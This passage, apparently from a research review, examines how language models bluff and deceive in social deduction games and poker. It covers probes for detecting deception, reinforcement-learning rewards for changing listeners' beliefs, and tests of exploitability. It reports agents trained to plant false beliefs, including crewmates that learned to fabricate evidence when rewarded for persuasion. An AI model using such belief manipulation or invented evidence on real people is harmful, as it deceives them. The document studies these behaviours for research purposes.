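Even a perfect detector of deceptive intent would not reveal a belief about another player. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, distinguish a conditioned response from tactical deception. A dog that whines at the door to be let out to play may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. A poker player who bluffs tactically has a belief about how the opponent will react, and would act differently if that belief changed. They add that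 it is unclear whether a model told to play a deceptive character intends to deceive.

In the invented Werewolf game, Player 3's false counter-claim is deceptive whether or not Player 1 trusts Player 4. The correct label is the same in both cases, so a probe could score a perfect 1.0 without containing any information about Player 1. The probes that Sobotka and colleagues trained don't show what a model believes about other players' beliefs either. An opponent's card, the secret word and the chameleon's identity are facts about the game, so an estimate of them is a first-order belief. In The Chameleon, the relevant second-order belief would be about whom Player 2 suspects, which the experiments did not test.

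### What a probe for another player's belief would need

Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment outside games, in which Zhu and others had two small models read stories about characters with false beliefs. Probes could separately decode what a character believed and what was true from the models' internal states. Steering the models along the probes' directions changed how well they answered questions about beliefs, including in tasks the probes had not been trained on.

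A similar experiment in Werewolf would record Player 3's activations just before it speaks and train a probe to predict how much a copy of Player 1 says it suspects Player 3. MafiaScope already collects such answers from copies of players. The probe would have to outperform a simple predictor based on who has accused whom, and give different readings for Player 1 and Player 2 when their suspicions differ. Among Us might suit this better, because players in different rooms see different things and an impostor often knows who could have seen what. If steering the reading for one witness changed what the impostor said to that witness, that would be good evidence that the impostor's belief about the witness influences its bluff.

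Such a probe might be hard to build. According to van Duijn and colleagues, later work by Bortoletto and others found that models' representations of the true state of a story are fairly stable, but their representations of other people's beliefs change with details of the prompt that shouldn't matter. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions did better. A probe that worked with one version of the Werewolf prompt could therefore fail when the prompt is reworded, even if the players' beliefs stay the same.

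## How model bluffs compare with computed strategies

Researchers can compare a model's bluffs with computed ones without looking inside the model. They can measure how often it bluffs, whether the rate changes with the opponent, and how much an opponent who knew its habits could win from it. They can also check whether it gives a reason. The two kinds of bluff differ on every point:

| | Equilibrium bluff | Language model's unaided bluff |
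|---|---|---|
| How often | At a rate that the payoffs determine | Largely by habit, with too little randomness |
| Changes with the opponent | No | Sometimes in the model's notes, with little evidence that this helps |
| Exploitable | Not in two-player zero-sum games | Probably, but by an unknown amount |
| Reason | None | Usually one, which may not have produced the bluff |

The evidence about models comes partly from Werewolf, which has no agreed solution, and partly from poker, where programs can compute a good approximation of one.

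### Knowing the right rate and playing it

A model can write the correct probabilities for its moves and still not follow them. In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to work out the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors and then choose a move. In all 100 games it correctly wrote that a player should choose each move a third of the time, but its own choices clearly favored Rock. An opponent who always played Paper would have beaten it. To play the equilibrium, the model has to give the three words equal probability when it writes its choice, and writing the correct probabilities first doesn't ensure that.

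The same problem appeared in a seven-player Werewolf game with two werewolves, a seer, three villagers and a doctor, who protects one player each night. On the first night, the werewolves should choose their victim at random so that the doctor can't predict it, but an unaided model tended to choose Player 0. The doctor should protect itself. If the werewolves choose at random among the five players who aren't werewolves, this saves the victim 20% of the time, compared with about 13% for protecting a random other player. The model protected somebody else 38% of the time. When two players both claimed to be the seer, a villager abstained from voting 69% of the time, although at least one of the two had to be lying.

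The doctor's best choice depends on how the werewolves choose their targets, though. The doctor should protect itself only if they choose unpredictably, and these werewolves did not. If they usually attack Player 0, a doctor who has noticed should protect Player 0.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar habit in Liar's Poker, where players make rising bids on how often a digit appears across all hands. OpenAI's models calculated the probabilities, bid deterministically and generally assumed that nobody was bluffing. The researchers found no sign in one model's reasoning traces that it adapted to the other player or considered whether a bluff now might help it later. An equilibrium strategy also ignores the opponent, but randomness protects it from exploitation, and the model's bids lacked that randomness.

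### A network that chooses among the model's ideas

To correct these habits, Xu, Yu and colleagues let the language model propose actions and had a separate program choose among them. Their agent works in three stages:

1. GPT-3.5 sorts what it has seen and heard into facts, probable truths and probable lies. It also guesses each player's role and rates how reliable that player is.
2. It proposes three strategically different actions, with a reason for each.
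3. A small neural network gives each proposal a probability, and the agent picks one accordingly.

The network was trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. Winning earned most of the reward, and actions such as a correct vote earned smaller amounts. The network trained alongside earlier versions of itself and alongside language models with fixed styles, such as a quiet follower and an aggressive accuser. After training, the werewolves chose their first victim almost uniformly at random, and the doctor protected itself 94% of the time.

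The researchers then removed the parts one after another and played each version against the full agent:

| Version | Wins as village | Wins as werewolves |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 30% | 70% |
| Model chooses among its own three proposals | 23% | 61% |
| Model proposes only one action | 22% | 61% |
| Model also skips the role guesses | 16% | 54% |

Writing three proposals instead of one barely helped when the model chose among them itself. It could evidently write a better move than the one it would have picked. The network also raised GPT-4's win rate from 23% to 35%, though it had not trained with GPT-4.

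The evidence that the network improved bluffing in speech is weaker. The agent won 66% of its games as a werewolf when the network chose only its votes and night actions, and 70% when the network also chose its statements, a difference within the margin of error.

The researchers also recruited 160 people. In games with six humans, the seventh player won as a werewolf 67% of the time when it was the agent, 66% when it was another human and 54% when it was an unaided model. Each figure has a margin of six to eight points. The agent played about as well as these volunteers, who knew which player was the AI.

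### Turning speech into a list a solver can use

The network could choose only from what GPT-3.5 proposed. In *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025) went further and changed what the model proposes, using counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). CFR needs a finite list of actions, and there is no such list of things a werewolf might say. Their method, latent space policy optimization, creates one:

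1. A small open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, plays 1,000 games against itself. Whenever a player speaks, the model writes three different statements and uses one at random.
2. Another program converts each statement into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that statements with similar meanings get similar lists. A standard clustering method then sorts the statements into groups, initially three for werewolves and two for every other role.
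3. The researchers replace free speech with a choice of group and leave the votes and night actions as they were. A version of CFR that uses neural networks to estimate regrets then looks for a good strategy in this simpler game.
4. They return to the original statements and use the regrets to mark which of the three alternatives belongs to the better group. Further training makes the model more likely to write the preferred statement and less likely to write the others.
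5. The retrained model plays new games, each role gets one more group, and the process repeats.

(The paper describes the statement with lower regret as the preferred one. By its own formula, higher regret means that a strategy would have earned more, so this is presumably a slip.)

In one group of statements from the first round, werewolves accidentally revealed their role. That group later disappeared, and new groups appeared in which werewolves posed as the seer with invented results, or defended their partner and directed suspicion elsewhere. The untrained model had already sometimes posed as the seer or doctor, so the false seer claim did not come from the solver. The language model had learned this bluff from human text, and the solver's regrets then affected how often the model used it.

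The agent's win rate as werewolves against its own final version rose from 54% after the first round to 63% after the second and 73% after the third. Its win rate as the village rose from 18% to 27%. The group's earlier agent, with the separate network, won 69% as werewolves in the same test. The margins of error are about 11 points, so the newer agent's 4-point lead could easily be due to chance.

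The solver also worked on a much simpler game than Werewolf. By the third round, werewolf statements were sorted into only five groups, too few to distinguish them by both kind and target. A false accusation against the player everybody trusts could fall into the same group as one against the player everybody doubts, and the solver would then assign them the same value. It could learn how often to pose as the seer, but little about whom to accuse based on what Player 1 believes. CFR also isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium with this many players, and nobody trained an opponent to look for the agent's weaknesses.

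### What the reason explains when a solver chose

An equilibrium strategy comes without reasons. These agents still write them, although another program made the choice or shaped it.

In one example from the 2024 agent, a werewolf believes that Player 1 is probably the real seer. The language model first proposes claiming to be the seer and accusing Player 1, because the village might then vote Player 1 out. Its second proposal is to cast suspicion on Players 2 and 3 to create confusion, and its third is to say little so that the others start to question one another. The record will contain a fluent reason for whichever action the network picks. That reason helps explain why the language model proposed the action, but not why the network preferred it to the other two.

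The reason might still have some influence, because the network reads each proposal together with its reason. Swapping reasons between proposals would show how much the reasons matter, but Xu, Yu and colleagues did not try this.

In one example of a chosen bluff, a werewolf reasons that it is the last to speak and nobody has claimed to be the seer, so it should make that claim and name an innocent player as a werewolf. Its reasoning about when a false claim is safe is sensible, since nobody can answer the claim before the vote. The werewolf predicts that the claim will draw suspicion away but doesn't attribute a belief to any particular player.

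The retrained Llama model plays without a solver and writes both its private reasoning and its statement. Its training favored statements according to their group, whatever reasoning came with them. For example, the training encouraged a statement from a favored group even if the werewolf wrongly thought that the villagers trusted Player 4. The reasoning is more likely to explain what the groups leave out, such as the target and the wording. An experimenter who edited a belief in the reasoning should therefore look for a change in whom the werewolf accuses, not only in whether it bluffs.

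For *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) built about 5,000 training examples in which a solver chose the action and a language model then wrote professional-sounding reasoning for it. Their final system, ToolPoker, gets the action and the relevant odds from a solver during play and writes its explanation around them. Such an explanation can be right about why a move is good even though it played no part in the choice. The researchers also had a model score how well ordinary language models' reasoning matched their actions, and the scores ranged from 1.53 to 1.88 out of 2. An explanation written to fit a solver's choice can score a perfect 2, so the score doesn't measure whether the reasoning reflects how the action was chosen.

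A player can also improve while writing less. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to play single roles in Avalon and rewarded only for winning. Only the Assassin, who can win by identifying Merlin at the end, improved clearly and steadily. Its responses quickly became shorter, often just a brief agreement during the missions, and it focused on the final guess. Little of its growing skill at finding Merlin showed in what it wrote, so a lack of written reasoning about other players is poor evidence that a trained model has learned nothing about them.

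### Rewarding speech for what the listeners believe

The solver's regrets depend on who wins. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded statements directly for changing the listeners' beliefs. Their version of Among Us has four crewmates and one impostor, all played by a language model with only 1.5 billion parameters. Before the discussion and after each message, the software asks every living crewmate whom they would vote for and records the probability each gives to the real impostor. The reward for a crewmate's message is

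r = B(after) − B(before)

where B is the sum of those probabilities. Suppose three crewmates give the real impostor 20%, 30% and 40%, and after a message they give 50%, 40% and 40%. B rises from 0.9 to 1.3, so the speaker earns 0.4. The impostor's reward has the opposite sign, so it would earn 0.3 for a reply that brought B back down to 1.0.

The researchers also trained the crewmates to name the real impostor, since players can't learn from messages they don't know how to interpret. Crewmates trained with the complete method won twice as often as those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only winning and completing tasks. Most of the improvement came from training them to name the impostor, and the reward for speaking added relatively little.

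A message earns the reward if it moves listeners toward the truth, even if the message is false. So the crewmates learned to make up evidence when it was convincing enough to get the impostor voted out. They had no role to hide, so counting false statements would be an especially bad way to measure bluffing in this game.

The impostors learned to respond to accusations by accusing somebody else and to copy the way crewmates talk. Crewmates who had not seen the murder sometimes believed them. Listeners' beliefs guided this bluffing during training, but the software measured those beliefs, so the impostor never had to estimate them. Naming a player generally made others more likely to vote against that player, and an impostor could exploit this without distinguishing one listener from another. The method includes no private reasoning step, so there is no reasoning trace to check for estimates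 of what each listener believed.

Unlike the Werewolf agents, these crewmates faced opponents trained to beat them. Each side repeatedly trained against earlier versions of the other, and the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%. That suggests they were hard for impostors of the same size and training to exploit, though a more capable opponent might find weaknesses.

The players could also invent private conventions. In some early runs, the crewmates learned to stay silent and vote out whoever spoke, which worked almost perfectly at first but would fail against an impostor that had learned the convention. The researchers prevented this by keeping one crewmate's behavior fixed, so the others had to communicate in a way it already understood.

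Training can also reward a bluffer based on votes instead of beliefs. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues trained models to play the Minion in One Night Werewolf, who knows who the werewolf is and wins with it. The Minion chose a target and earned a reward when the others voted for that target and not for the werewolf. Across five small models, the share of votes that hit the target rose by between 2 and 29 percentage points. Gains also varied from 7 to 26 points across four runs with the same model. As with the impostors, a higher score shows that the speaker's words influenced the votes, but not that the speaker knew what each listener thought.

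### How much an informed opponent could win

Poker researchers measure a strategy's weakness by its exploitability, which *BluffJAX* (2026) defines as what the best possible opponent gains against it. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. Random play in Kuhn poker, the three-card game described earlier, has an exploitability of 0.4583 chips per hand.

A player with the wrong rate of bluffing can be exploitable and still do well against an equilibrium opponent. In equilibrium, Kuhn poker's second player wins 1/18 of a chip per hand on average and bluffs with a third of jacks after a check. A second player who never bluffs but otherwise follows the equilibrium still wins 1/18 against an equilibrium opponent, because betting and checking with a jack earn the same. But if the opponent notices that this player bets after a check only when holding a king, they can fold every queen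 to that bet and bet every king of their own. The opponent then wins 1/18 per hand instead of losing it, so never bluffing costs the second player 1/9 of a chip per hand.

The largest poker test of language models is limited in what it can show about bluffing. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) had each model play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against a program that plays close to equilibrium. In March 2026 the best model, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per hundred hands, after an adjustment for luck. GPT-4 had lost 136, and a player who always folded lost about 65. The models had improved greatly but were still much weaker than the program.

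Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake: taking an action that a perfect opponent would punish at once, and taking reasonable actions at the wrong rates. Their program doesn't adapt to its opponents, so the losses reflect only the first kind, and a model could bluff far too rarely without losing anything for it in this test.

The models' choices of starting hands suggest that they get the rates wrong. When the opponent raised first, GPT-5.3 raised again with only its very best hands and called with almost everything else, so an observant opponent could fold to the second raise. The models also mixed their actions much less than the program did, and seemed to consider only the hand they held rather than all the hands they could have. The researchers reasonably infer that the models are "likely highly exploitable", but they did not measure how exploitable they are.

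The success rate of a player's bluffs doesn't show how closely its bluffing matches a computed strategy. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025) compared a CFR program with DQN, which learns by trial and error, in a slightly larger game than Kuhn poker. Both programs bluffed without being taught to. CFR bluffed more often, but the two programs' bluffs succeeded at about the same rate.

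### Bluffs based on notes about an opponent

A player who sticks to equilibrium rates also gives up the extra profit from opponents who fold too often. A language model that tracked its opponents could pursue that profit, and Lin and Hou (2026) report in *Readable Minds* that theirs did.

Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played Texas hold'em together for 100 hands per session. In half of the sessions, each player could keep a file of notes between hands. In half, the prompt included advice on poker strategy. The four combinations had five sessions each, which makes 20 sessions and about 6,000 hands counted once per player. The researchers separated simple bluffs, made with a weak hand regardless of the opponent, from bluffs made because the player's model of an opponent predicted a fold. They also compared each player's choices before the first shared cards with a chart of cautious play:

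| Notes | Strategy advice | Choices matching the chart | Hands with a simple bluff | Hands with a bluff based on an opponent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 67% | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| Yes | No | 68% | 16.4% | 11.6% |
| No | Yes | 79% | 14.0% | 0% |
| No | No | 78% | 19.8% | 0% |

Some of the notes contain what the impostors' traces lacked. One player wrote that an opponent named Doyle "folds to aggression on the turn", the third round of betting. It then raised with a nine and a six in three consecutive rounds until its opponent folded. Another note reads "He knows I'm tight so my bluffs will get through". Here the player attributes a specific belief to a particular opponent and infers from it that bluffing will work.

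Lin and Hou conclude that memory is necessary for this behavior, but the way they measured it nearly guarantees that result. They rated how players modeled their opponents by reading the players' notes, and players without memory were forbidden to write any. A player without memory might have bluffed because an opponent had just folded three times, but the bluff would presumably have counted as simple because there was no written model. The notes were also less spontaneous than the paper suggests, because even players without strategy advice were told to track their opponents.

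The paper's abstract describes the lower match with the chart as a departure from optimal play to exploit opponents, but the chart isn't a computed strategy. It has players raise with the best 15% or 25% of starting hands, depending on their position, and fold the rest. According to the paper's methods section, optimal play with three players involves about 45% to 55% of hands. Players in all four conditions played about 35%, so a player who departed from the chart may have moved closer to optimal play. Players with notes chose differently, but the comparison doesn't show that they chose worse by the standard of an equilibrium.

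Lin and Hou's paper also doesn't show that players profited from having notes. All three players in a session had the same access to notes, and one player's winnings were the others' losses, so players with notes couldn't come out ahead as a group however good the notes were. The paper reports the gap between the richest and poorest player, which averaged 45,246 chips with notes and advice and 22,535 with advice alone. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.15), and a large gap could come from one player's blunders as easily as from another's skill. The larger figure is also puzzling, since three players who start with 10,000 chips each can't end up more than 30,000 apart unless somebody buys more chips, which the paper doesn't mention.

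The accuracy of the notes suggests how much a player could have gained by using them. Of 56 descriptions of opponents, 55.4% were right about the direction in which the opponent differed from the others, but the sample is too small to distinguish this from chance. The more emphatic descriptions tended to be of players who differed more. But all the players were copies of one model, so there may have been few real differences to find.

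Suppose a player bluffs with a bet the size of the pot, which is profitable only if the opponent folds more than half the time. Opponents fold 60% of the time when the note "folds to aggression" is right and 40% when it is wrong. If the note is always right, each bluff earns an average of 0.2 of the pot (0.6 − 0.4). If it is right 55% of the time, opponents fold 51% of the time and each bluff earns an average of only 0.02. Notes this unreliable would have left little profit even if the players had acted on them perfectly.

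Some evidence suggests that the notes affected play. After a player's first note about an opponent, its behavior toward that opponent changed about twice as much as the behavior of players without notes did around an arbitrary hand. However, a direct before-and-after test found no significant change (p = 0.26). The first notes also tended to come within the first seven hands, and rates calculated from so few hands would often differ from later ones by chance.

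*AlphaExploitem* uses a better test for a poker program trained to exploit weak opponents. It measures the program's winnings against each type of opponent separately, then against an equilibrium strategy to check that the program has not become weak in general. In Leduc hold'em, the program won more than a comparison program against every weak opponent, with the largest gains against the most exploitable ones, and came close to breaking even against the equilibrium strategy.

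Claude could take the same test by playing with and without notes against fixed opponents, some of whom fold too often and some too rarely. If its notes help it bluff well, it should bluff more against opponents who fold too often, bluff less against those who fold too rarely, and earn more from both. A third condition could label each opponent's notes with another opponent's name, which is the same control as the shuffled beliefs suggested earlier.
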